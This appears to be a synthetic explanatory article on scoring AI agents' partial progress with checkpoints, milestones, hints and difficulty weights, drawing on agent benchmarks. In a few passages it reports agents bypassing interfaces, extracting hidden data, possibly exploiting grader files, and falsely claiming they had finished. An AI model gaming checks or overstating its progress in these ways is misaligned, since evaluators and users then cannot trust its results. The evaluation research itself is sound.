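# Partial credit, subtask milestones and hints as measures of progress on unsolved tasks

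## Why pass/fail scores say little about unsolved tasks

Partial credit, subtask milestones and hints are ways of measuring how close an AI system has come to finishing a task that no AI system can yet finish. Evaluators, meaning the companies, institutes and academics who test these systems, use them because every system usually scores zero on such a task under pass/fail scoring. A system that nearly finished gets the same zero as one that couldn't begin, so the scores are almost useless for judging whether the ability is a month or many years away.

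Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines a *task* as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. An *agent* is a language model together with the software that lets it act, for example by opening files or running commands. A *run* is one attempt by an agent, and the same agent may complete a task in one run and fail it in another. The *success rate* is the probability that a run completes the whole task unaided. People also use the term for the share of runs that did, which is only an estimate of that probability. A *pass/fail score* is 1 if the run completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. It usually depends on the state of the world at the end of the run. In Anthropic's example, an agent that says it has booked a flight passes only if the reservation is in the database.

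Scores of zero have not become rare on tasks at the limit of what AI can do, even as models have improved, partly because evaluators keep looking for harder tasks. *ZeroBench* (2026) is a set of questions about images, filtered until the leading models of the day scored 0%. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AIs tried 68 mathematical problems that were open as of August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, which mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, came out as a pilot in January 2026. The first AI solution came in March, according to Epoch AI. Until then the count was zero, and it would also have been zero if the first solution had been ten years away.

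### How much a zero rules out

Suppose an agent fails ten runs out of ten. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − *p*)^10. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures are compatible with an agent that succeeds about one time in four. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give the general formula for the highest event rate compatible with *n* trials without an event, 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. They write about side effects in medicine, and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a handful of patients had none. Much the same caution applies to concluding that an agent lacks a dangerous ability because it failed a handful of attempts.

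More failed runs lower the upper limit on the true success rate only slowly, to about 3% after 100 straight failures and 0.3% after 1,000. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that it takes an average of 1/*p* runs to see one success, where *p* is the true success rate. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, the average is 10,000 runs, and there is a 37% chance that even this many runs will produce no successes. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each AI $300 per problem. At that price, 10,000 runs at a single problem would cost up to $3 million.

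Pass/fail scores are even less useful for comparing agents. If one agent has a true success rate of 1 in 50 and another has a rate of 1 in 100,000, there is about an 82% chance that both will score zero in ten runs each. Error bars can hide this uncertainty. The standard error is usually calculated from the observed rate, so it is zero when the observed rate is zero. A table may then report "0% ± 0%", which looks exact even though it may be among the least certain results in the table. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that a standard error of zero does not establish that the true rate is zero.

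A model can also fail because the task is broken. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores 0% over many runs, the task or its grading is most often at fault. One of its own models, Opus 4.5, first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grading rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". It scored 95% after repairs to the test and with less restrictive agent software. The standard safeguard is a *reference solution*, a correct solution that people have written or checked. It proves that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a right answer, but nobody has one for an open research problem.

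### A task in five steps

An invented example makes it easier to see what evaluators might measure instead. An agent gets a folder of 400 files from the computer of a disused weather station. It has to produce a list of the rainfall in each month of 1987. There are five steps:

1. Find the file that holds the 1987 readings.
2. Convert it from its obsolete format into a readable table.
3. Notice that the station's clock was wrong from April onwards, and correct the dates.
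4. Add up the rainfall for each month.
5. Write the twelve totals to a file in the layout that the task prescribes.

The pass/fail score depends on whether the final file matches the reference solution. An agent that never opens the folder scores 0, and so does one that finds and decodes the readings but overlooks the clock and then adds up the wrong months without arithmetic errors.

*Partial credit* is a score between 0 and 1 for a run that completes part of the task. To award it, the evaluator needs *checkpoints*, which are intermediate results that a person or program can check, such as the right file, a readable table, or dates that agree with the reference solution. If all five steps count equally, the agent that overlooked the clock gets 2/5, or 0.4. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether it deserves extra credit for laying out the wrong totals correctly. A *milestone*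 is a checkpoint that the evaluator assumes every solution must reach, in a fixed order. That assumption is easy to get wrong. If the folder also contains a typed annual report with the correct totals, an agent can copy them and pass without using the readings.

With these terms, "how close is the agent?" comes apart into three questions.

An *unaided run* measures how far the agent gets alone. The evaluator gives the agent only the task and records the checkpoints it reaches.

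An evaluator can test how well a system does each step when the earlier ones are done for it. Each step is then a *subtask*, a part of the task that the evaluator sets and scores separately. For the monthly sums, the evaluator puts a table with corrected dates into the folder and asks only for the totals. This kind of starting state is called a *prepared start*.

In a *guided run*, the evaluator gives the agent *hints*, pieces of information that make the next step easier, such as "compare the dates with the station's logbook". The evaluator then measures how much help the agent used before it succeeded.

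Checkpoints, prepared starts and hints can rank the same agents differently. Suppose that agent A, working alone, always decodes the obsolete format into a readable table but never notices the clock error. Agent B decodes the format in only one run out of ten, but when it has a readable table, it finds the clock error half the time. Both do everything else reliably. A is clearly ahead on checkpoints reached in unaided runs. When both start from a prepared table, B is far better at finding the clock error. With a single hint about the clock, A finishes every time, while B finishes half the time with a single hint about the format.

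But of the two, only B can finish the task alone, so an evaluator who counted only checkpoints would have chosen the wrong agent. B's chance of finishing is about 1 in 20 (0.1 × 0.5), though this calculation rests on assumptions that real tasks often break. At that rate, ten pass/fail runs would all fail about 60% of the time.

Some evaluations have found differences between models that whole-task scores hide. When the ZeroBench team asked each model every main question five times and counted only questions with five correct answers, every model scored 0%. The models' scores differed on 334 easier subquestions, where the best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, answered 81 correctly. In a guide, Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because a customer-service agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than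 one that fails immediately. It also advises against checking that an agent followed a particular sequence of steps, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers missed. An evaluation can follow both pieces of advice, but they can conflict, as the annual report in the weather folder shows.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Much of the interest in finer scores began with a dispute about how language models' abilities change with size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached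 68 billion. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Dangerous skills might appear in the same way.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing scoring had produced much of the suddenness with which abilities seemed to appear. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is *p*^5. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by token edit distance, the number of tokens (here, roughly, digits) that must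 be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer. Scored this way, the same answers showed a smooth improvement instead of a jump. They also wrote more test problems, and with these even the smallest models scored above chance on exact accuracy. Some of the original zeros had therefore come from tests with too few problems to detect a low success rate. They concluded that some of the reported sudden abilities looked like products of the analysis, but did not claim that sudden abilities are impossible.

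The main reply is that people often care only about the complete result. In an example from Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Edit distance can also be a poor measure of arithmetic. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 2724 in place of 9724, which is one token away from correct but off by 7,000. Safety rules are often all-or-nothing too. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or evaluator has said that something must change, such as the safeguards around a model. If that level is the completion of some harmful task, a model that completes four fifths of the task does not reach it.

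This seems right about what matters in the end, but it doesn't settle whether partial scores are useful. Even if only the finished list of rainfall totals has any value, one may still want to know that a list is coming. Wei allowed that a smoother substitute measure would be very significant if it made the complete result predictable, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. In the 2022 work, the models' cross-entropy loss (roughly, how low a probability they assign to the correct answer) had improved while their accuracy was still flat, but nobody had been able to use that improvement to predict where accuracy would take off. Continuous scores also don't always smooth the curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports two such scores on two large multiple-choice tests, and both still turned sharply at about the same point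 in training as plain accuracy did.

The problem is worse for agents than for arithmetic, because agents' tasks are longer and one mistake can derail everything after it. Højmark and colleagues observe that a slight drop in an agent's error rate can therefore greatly raise its overall success. On a task of 50 steps, all of them necessary, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes in 8% of its runs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes in 61%. Step-by-step scores would show an agent getting closer to success, provided that someone can name the steps. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out that nobody knows how to break many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved them. The evaluator knew about the clock in the weather files task in advance, but in an open mathematics problem the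 equivalent of the clock may be what everybody is missing.

### What an early warning has to do

To give early warning of an ability, a measure must move before the first full success. The time between its first signal and that success is the *lead time*, which has to be long enough for someone to act. The measure must also rarely move when no success follows, because a score that always drifts upward will rise before every success but also when none is coming. Suppose each new generation of models decodes the weather station's files more reliably than the last, but none notices the clock. The average checkpoint score rises every year, and an evaluator who takes each rise as a sign of imminent success is wrong every time.

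To tell a warning from a false alarm, evaluators have to decide beforehand how large a change in the score counts as a signal and how soon success must follow. Tasks that models eventually solved can show how long before success the signal appeared, but to find false alarms, evaluators also need tasks where the score rose and models kept failing.

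## Counting the checkpoints an agent reaches unaided

The most direct way to grade an unsolved task is to count the checkpoints an agent reaches unaided. Someone first has to decide what the checkpoints are, when to look for them and how much each is worth. These choices can change a score considerably even if the agent does the same things.

### Turning a task into checks

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate an Apple desktop computer. One task is to create a calendar and add three events to it. Its four checkpoints are that the calendar exists and that it contains each of the three events. For each checkpoint, a short program fetches the relevant fact from the computer and compares it with the expected value. An agent that creates the calendar but adds only two of the events scores 3/4, or 0.75. The benchmark's 140 tasks that involve several applications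 have an average of 4.1 checkpoints each.

A check can also give a score between 0 and 1. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, use such checks in 46 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. If the agent has to reproduce a published measurement, it gets 1 for a value within tolerance and less as the error grows. If it has to play many levels of a game, it gets the fraction of levels it wins. The score for the whole run, *R*, is a weighted average over the *k* checks:

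*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *r* is the result of a check and *w* is its weight. The weights are equal by default, but sometimes the final goal has a larger weight.

In many of these tasks, the agent has to repair a broken program and could cheat by hard-coding the answers to the examples it can see. Most of the credit therefore depends on hidden cases, such as rotated images or files with renamed fields. The reference solution has to score 1.0 on all of them before a task enters the benchmark.

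Some steps are hard to check because they don't produce a file. In the weather station task, a program can easily test whether a readable table exists and has the right dates, but not whether the agent found the right file, because the agent may recognise the file without writing anything down. The evaluator could search the agent's command log, but opening a file doesn't prove that the agent understood what it was. A grader that checks only files can't give credit for this step until the agent completes the next one. Checkpoint scores therefore tend to measure output, and an agent that does a lot of useful reading before it writes anything will seem to have made little progress.

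### The best moment or the last one

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, proposed an early form of checkpoint scoring, the *progress rate*, for agents in simulated households, games, websites and office tools. They split a goal into *k* subgoals, *g*₁ to *g*ₖ. After each action, the grader compares the current state of the simulated world, *s*, with every subgoal. The match *f*(*s*, *g*) is 1 if the state meets the subgoal and 0 if it doesn't. The progress rate after *t* actions is the highest share of subgoals matched in any state so far:

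*r*(*t*) = the maximum, over all *i* from 0 to *t*, of [*f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*₁) + … + *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ)] / *k*

One task, putting a clean egg in the microwave, has four subgoals: open the fridge, take an egg out, wash it in the sink and put it in the microwave. When OpenAI's GPT-4 opened the fridge, its progress rate went from 0 to 0.25. For some tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, the grader compares the current table with the correct one instead of using subgoals.

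A progress rate can never fall, because it is the agent's highest score so far. MacAgentBench and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench instead score the computer's final state. Suppose an agent in the weather task finds the readings, converts them and corrects the dates. It then reruns its conversion program, which overwrites the corrected table with the uncorrected one, and runs out of time. Its best-so-far score is 3/5 and its final-state score is 2/5.

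The lower score better describes what the user gets, while the higher one is better evidence that the agent can find the clock error, which may be what an evaluator most wants to know. But to complete a task, an agent also has to keep its finished work intact, and a best-so-far score doesn't reflect failures to do that.

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents lose credit they have already earned. They extended the benchmark to 77 tasks, gave 15 models up to three hours per task and graded the work every 30 minutes. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these losses came in games and puzzles, where one bad move can ruin a position or overwrite useful work. Gains were more common, with 181 runs gaining more than 0.05 after the first hour and 38 of those going on to pass.

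The time limit therefore matters. In the same experiment, 42% of the successes came after the first hour. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, which takes few but slow steps, ranked fourth with three hours and would have ranked ninth with one. A checkpoint score measures how far an agent gets in the time allowed, so a rise between two generations of models is weak evidence of progress if the later one also had longer to work.

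Some measures assume that an agent can't undo a completed milestone. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that converse with a simulated user, and a language model judges which subgoals they have met. The paper explicitly makes this assumption for one of its scores, the area under the curve of progress against conversational turns, which rewards agents for making progress early. The assumption is reasonable for a subgoal such as telling the user a price, but it would be wrong for the puzzles on which agents lost credit in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0.

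Gan, He and colleagues (2026) keep two records of progress in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. Current progress falls when an agent leaves a correct state or overwrites a valid entry, while attained progress is the highest level current progress has reached so far. This seems the best solution where an evaluator can grade a run repeatedly, since the gap between the two is the amount of progress the agent has undone.

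### Checkpoints that fit one route

Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the original problems so that each AgentBoard task has one sequence of subgoals. A fixed sequence makes scores easy to interpret. For example, 0.5 on the egg task means the agent has the egg but hasn't washed it. The agent can still take detours between subgoals, but fixing the sequence removes some of the freedom a real task would offer, and perhaps some of the difficulty of choosing a route.

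By contrast, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators for everyday and professional computer work, compares the final state with all the checkpoints, in any order, so agents can take different valid routes. A score of 0.5 then means only that the agent met checks worth half the credit. Two agents with that score may have completed different parts of the task, and one part may be much easier than the other.

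Checkpoints can still favor a particular route even when they don't have to be reached in order. Suppose an agent in the weather task writes one program that reads the obsolete format, corrects the dates and adds up the rainfall, without ever saving a readable table. If the totals are right, a checkpoint for the table would mark a finished job as incomplete. If the program has a mistake in its last line, the agent gets less credit than one that made the same mistake but saved its intermediate work. An evaluator can fix the first problem by giving full credit whenever the final result is correct. The second is harder to fix because the grader has little to examine.

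Sometimes evaluators deliberately require a particular route. In AgentBoard's database tasks, a correct answer counts only if the agent looked it up, because Ma and colleagues want to test tool use rather than the model's memory. That requirement makes sense for their purpose, but it would make less sense in a test of whether an agent can produce a dangerous result, where any route that works is a concern.

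### Holding credit back for the finish

Under plain counting, an agent that reaches four checkpoints out of five gets 0.8, even if the user can do nothing with the result. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), Xu, Song and colleagues gave agents jobs in a simulated software company and reserved half of the credit for full completion:

*S* = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*

*F* is 1 if the agent earns every point and 0 otherwise, so an unfinished run always scores below 0.5. For example, a run that passes three of five equally weighted checkpoints scores 0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. Passing a fourth checkpoint raises the score to 0.4, and passing the fifth raises it to 1.

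Giving unfinished runs half the score they would get from plain counting keeps readers from mistaking a nearly complete run for a complete one. But it adds no information about unfinished runs, and agents that never finish stay in the same order. It also makes averages harder to interpret. An agent that finishes 40% of its tasks and reaches no checkpoints in the rest averages 0.4, and so does an agent that reaches 80% of the checkpoints in every task but finishes none. Reporting the share of checkpoints and the completion rate separately avoids this confusion.

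Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench is more lenient. It counts a task as solved if *R* is at least 0.95, and also reports how many runs reach 1.0. The best model in the first version, xAI's Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks by the looser standard and 19.6% by the stricter one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 solved none, though its best run scored 0.94. A run that scores 0.95 passes whether the missing 5% is a small numerical error that nobody would mind or a failed test that makes the product useless.

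### Half the credit, a fifth of the tasks

The two kinds of score can be far apart on the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*. The benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account and checking them against bank charges. It must also take account of a new email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim. Each task has 27.25 checkpoints on average. Programs do most of the grading, and language models judge the remaining 11.53% of the total score.

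In June 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, earned 54.8% of the credit and completed 20.6% of the tasks. The first two columns below give the published results for several models. The last column gives the average credit per unfinished task, calculated from the first two by counting each completed task as full credit.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial credit | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
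|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |

The top three models could issue several actions in one step, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 issued one at a time, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. The average partial credit includes completed tasks, so it rises even when an agent only finishes more of the tasks it was already good at. The last column covers only unfinished tasks, which makes it more informative about the tasks that remain unsolved. But it can fall even when an agent improves, because tasks the agent had nearly finished drop out of the average once it completes them.

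OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial credit, but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks (18.2% against 13.0%). The benchmark paper concludes that extra computation mostly increases partial progress, and that the Claude Opus models are better at turning that progress into completed tasks. This is plausible, but the gap is only about six tasks out of 108, which could easily be luck. The larger pattern is more convincing. None of the models in that comparison completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes, yet partial scores on the longest tasks stayed high.

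Agents usually lost the remaining credit because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work, rather than because they clicked or coded poorly. If the first twenty checkpoints test routine steps and the last few test for these failures, an agent with 80% of the credit may still have most of the difficulty ahead of it, which a score that weights all checkpoints equally would not show.

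The gap between credit and completion also appears in the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Li and colleagues ran 17 models on its 46 tasks, for a total of 782 runs. Fifty runs passed at the 0.95 threshold, 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 fell in between. Ten models completed no task perfectly.

Ninety runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, nearly twice as many as passed, but most failures were not close. The 90-minute limit cut off 79% of the runs that didn't pass, and these interrupted runs scored between 0.10 and 0.35 on average, depending on the model.

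The second version produced higher scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.69 and passed 37 of the 77 tasks. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of what an unknown program does and must write one that behaves the same way. The average score on these tasks across all models is 0.221 with pass/fail scoring and 0.653 with a six-stage scale of partial credit. Li and colleagues take the difference as progress that pass/fail scoring misses. Some of it surely is, but its size depends on how easy they made the lower stages. Adding two more easy stages at the bottom would increase the difference for the same work.

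### Correct work marked wrong

A benchmark with thousands of checks will contain some that accept bad work and others that reject good work. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, a coding agent first drafted tests for each task. Two people then independently completed the task and looked for errors in the instructions and scoring, and several leading agents attempted it to expose problems the people had missed. The team also audited the tasks for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. In their example, the user wants the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the places along the way, so a driving route would also get credit. In a second audit, the team looked for acceptable work that the grader would reject, for instance over a harmless difference in formatting. They then loosened the check, tightened the instructions or removed the task.

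Gan and colleagues reviewed the failures of GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, an older pass/fail benchmark of 165 tasks on copies of websites. In each of the four settings they tested, human reviewers found 9 to 14 successes that the automatic grader had missed, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The largest correction raised it from 26.06% to 34.55%. In one run, the agent correctly worked out a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes but gave its final answer in an invalid format. Because the reviewers looked at failed runs alone, they could only raise the scores, and their figures don't measure how often the grader accepted bad work.

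Checks that wrongly reject correct work lower the completion rate more than they lower partial credit. Suppose each check independently rejects correct work 1% of the time. Perfect runs on a task with 27 checks would average 99% partial credit, but only 76% of them (0.99^27) would pass every check. Adding checkpoints makes partial credit less sensitive to a single bad check, but if completion requires passing all of them, it also adds chances for a correct run to be marked incomplete. When a benchmark reports high partial credit and few completions, a few faulty checks may be responsible.

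### Credit without the work

Fu and colleagues found the simplest kind of unearned credit, credit for doing nothing, in MacAgentBench. Two small versions of InternVL3.5 couldn't produce commands in the format that the agent software OpenClaw requires. They stopped after one step and completed none of the tasks, yet each scored 4.9 out of 100 on the tasks with several checkpoints. Some of the checkpoints test whether the agent has left other files alone, and an agent that does nothing passes them.

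These checks are useful because an agent that adds three events and deletes the rest of the calendar hasn't done the job well. But they also raise the score for doing nothing. With software that used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, the smaller InternVL3.5 model could at least act, but it completed no tasks and scored 5.4, hardly better than the 4.9 for doing nothing. An evaluator can find this baseline by grading an untouched computer, then subtract it and rescale the scores. If 4.9 becomes 0 and 100 stays 100, then 5.4 becomes about 0.5, and 12.9 becomes about 8.4. Alternatively, the evaluator can give credit for untouched files only when the agent has also completed some of the requested work.

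More capable agents can also earn credit through questionable shortcuts. *OSWORLD 2.0* examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about a third of tasks the agents bypassed the interface that a user would see, and in about 14% they extracted hidden data from an application. Whether they deserve the credit depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If only the result matters, a correct expense claim deserves credit however the agent filled in the form. But if the shortcut exists only because the test uses a home-made copy of a website, the score overstates what the agent could do on the real one.

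The worst case is an agent that finds the answers or the grading program. Interim grading makes this more likely, because the grader runs several times before the agent finishes and may leave files behind. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, Li and colleagues separated the grader from the agent's running programs and deleted its records before letting the agent continue. They also searched successful runs for signs that the agent had seen hidden test material, and kept only the runs without such signs. A search confined to successful runs would miss an agent that used this material to gain partial credit but still failed the task, and partial credit matters most for failed runs.

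Agents' own progress reports aren't a good substitute for checks. Of 102 failed GPT-5.5 runs that Gan and colleagues reviewed, 18 claimed at least 80% completion and seven claimed 100%. They could analyse verified progress in 40 of the failed runs that had used up all their allowed actions. It peaked at 56.2% on average and never reached 100%. The agent had written guidance for many of the tasks, so these runs weren't strictly unaided. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 92% of completion claims came in runs that never passed.

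That benchmark also gives agents a little help. When an agent says it has finished, the software grades the work and resumes the run if the work fails, so the agent can infer that something is wrong. GPT-6 Astra said it had finished 24 times on average in each run it didn't solve.

### Agreement with human judges

Even if every check works as intended, the count might not correspond to anything that people would call progress. Ma and colleagues tested this for AgentBoard. They collected 60 runs for each of eight kinds of task, and four people rated each run's progress as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% without seeing the automatically computed progress rate. The correlation between the average rating and this rate was above 0.95 for every kind of task, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The agreement is strong, but all four raters had co-written the paper. Ma and colleagues had also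 defined the subgoals, so the raters probably shared an idea of what counted as a step forward.

*MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, from the video game Minecraft. Its tasks have one to four subgoals, and the instructions leave out some of the necessary ones. An agent told to mine a certain block may have to work out that it needs a tool first. Each milestone is a simple check, such as whether the agent is carrying a particular item. People watched runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and rated them on a five-point scale. The average rating was close to 4 when the agent had reached all the milestones and below 3 when it had reached none.

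The ratings move in the right direction, so the milestones seem to track something real. But the difference is modest for a comparison between complete success and no recorded progress, and it comes from one model. People had also already rejected about a fifth of the candidate tasks, and about a third of those with four subgoals, for faults such as milestones that didn't match their subgoals. The result therefore applies to checkpoints that people have reviewed, and unreviewed ones would probably do worse. Neither comparison tests whether a rising score comes before a first success.

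The Minecraft results also show that the average share of milestones an agent reaches can stay almost the same while its completion rate falls. On tasks with two subgoals, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 56.7% of the milestones and completed 32.7% of the tasks. With three subgoals the figures were 55.4% and 20.7%, and with four they were 53.4% and 12.3%. An evaluator who saw only the milestone scores would think the agent was almost as good at tasks with four subgoals as at tasks with two, though it completed the longer ones less than half as often.

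## Weighting steps of unequal difficulty

Giving every checkpoint equal weight measures progress accurately only if the steps are equally hard, and in most tasks they aren't. In the weather station task, an agent gets 40% for completing two of the five steps, finding the right file and decoding it. It still has to notice that the clock was wrong, which may be harder than the other four steps together.

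Equal weights also make the score depend on how finely the evaluator divides the task. Suppose the evaluator replaces the decoding checkpoint with three smaller ones: identify the format, read the header and extract the rows. The same agent now scores 4/7, or 57%, for the same work. To put steps on a common scale, evaluators can use the time a person needs for each step, an expert's judgement of its difficulty, or the results of many AI models.

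### Human time as a weight

If steps are weighted by time, splitting a step doesn't change its total weight, because the parts together take as long as the whole. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) uses time weights to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do. It splits 19,281 work tasks into 99,157 subtasks and gives each subtask a share of its task's time. Language models rated what AI could do with each subtask, and a task's rating is the time-weighted average of its subtasks' ratings. Rating whole tasks instead gave lower and coarser scores, which tracked actual AI adoption slightly less well. This comparison supports rating subtasks separately, but it doesn't test time weights against equal ones.

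Suppose a person needs 5 minutes to find the weather readings, 60 to decode them, 20 to find and correct the clock error, 10 to add up the rainfall and 5 to write the file. An agent that stops after decoding has done 65 minutes' worth of a 100-minute job, so it scores 65% when steps are weighted by time, compared with 40% when they are weighted equally. The time-weighted score fairly measures how much work the agent has saved someone, but it may be a worse measure of how close the agent is to finishing than the equally weighted score.

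The times are also uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, rates whole tasks by how long they take humans. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that about 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. If the clock step takes 60 minutes instead of 20, the agent's score falls from 65% to 46%. METR adds that the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. The step with the largest time weight is therefore the most likely to be weighted too heavily.

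The measured difficulty of a step also depends on whom the evaluator times. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same software issues, and that agents' results matched the contractors' times better. The researchers calculated task lengths from successful attempts only, and 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Under this rule, a step that people either see at once or never see would get a short time, and the clock error could well be such a step.

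Even exact times wouldn't be proportional to difficulty, because in Kwa and colleagues' model difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time. Each doubling of the time cuts an agent's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. Time would be a natural weight if every human minute carried the same risk of failure. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandons an earlier hypothesis of this kind and concludes that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce this pattern, because runs on the hard ones tend to fail early, so the late steps of any one task aren't necessarily easier.

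What time has in its favor is that an evaluator can measure it before any AI has completed the task.

### Experts' scores for cyber operations

Experts can also score a step's difficulty before any model has passed it. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents version 0.5 of a system for scoring the difficulty of simulated cyberattacks. Irregular sells evaluations of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

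The designers of a scenario first break it into ordered steps. They score each step, usually from 0 to 10, on five capabilities: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, gathering intelligence, manipulating people and avoiding detection. Written tables guide the scores. For the breadth of reconnaissance, for example, 0 means that the scenario supplies the target, and 10 means a hardened target that works against being found. If *c*₁ to *c*₅ are the five capability scores, the step's score is

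*s* = ln(e^*c*₁ + e^*c*₂ + … + e^*c*₅ − 4)

Subtracting 4 makes the step's score 0 when all five capabilities score 0. Because of the exponentials, the hardest capability largely sets the result. A step with 3.0 for writing exploits, 1.9 for avoiding detection and 0 for the rest scores 3.2. Irregular combines the *n* steps of a scenario in the same way and adds a fifth of a separate score, *o*, for planning and coordinating the whole operation:

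*D* = *o*/5 + ln(e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step imitation of attacks by APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step, moving to a second computer with stolen credentials, scores 3.4, and a later data-collection step scores 0.8. The planning score of 4.2 adds 0.84, and the total is 5.4, in the range Irregular calls medium.

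These scores measure difficulty, not credit, but weights based on them would be very unequal. If each step's weight were proportional to its contribution inside the logarithm (e^*s* − 1), the hardest step would be worth about 30% of the credit and the later collection step about 1%. Equal weights would give each step 10%.

Such weights would be better only if the experts judge difficulty correctly. Irregular calls the scale subjective and has colleagues review the scores before it launches a new scenario. The scale rates difficulty for people, from newcomers to top experts, because difficulty for models is a less established idea. Irregular's introduction doesn't compare the scores with the steps at which models fail. Until someone does, the step-by-step profile seems more useful than the total, since readers can at least see which judgements the total depends on.

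### Difficulty estimated from models' results

The branch of statistics used to design school examinations, item response theory, estimates difficulty from the results. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies to pass/fail results on coding benchmarks. Each agent has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

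P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The *logistic function* σ turns any number into a probability. An agent whose ability equals a step's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. The chance is 73% if the agent's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 5% if it is three units below. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of results.

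*CWE-bench* (2026) fitted this model to agents' results on 250 defensive security tasks. Unlike an average score, the fit showed that 66 tasks had an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so the model predicts that even this agent would fail them more often than not.

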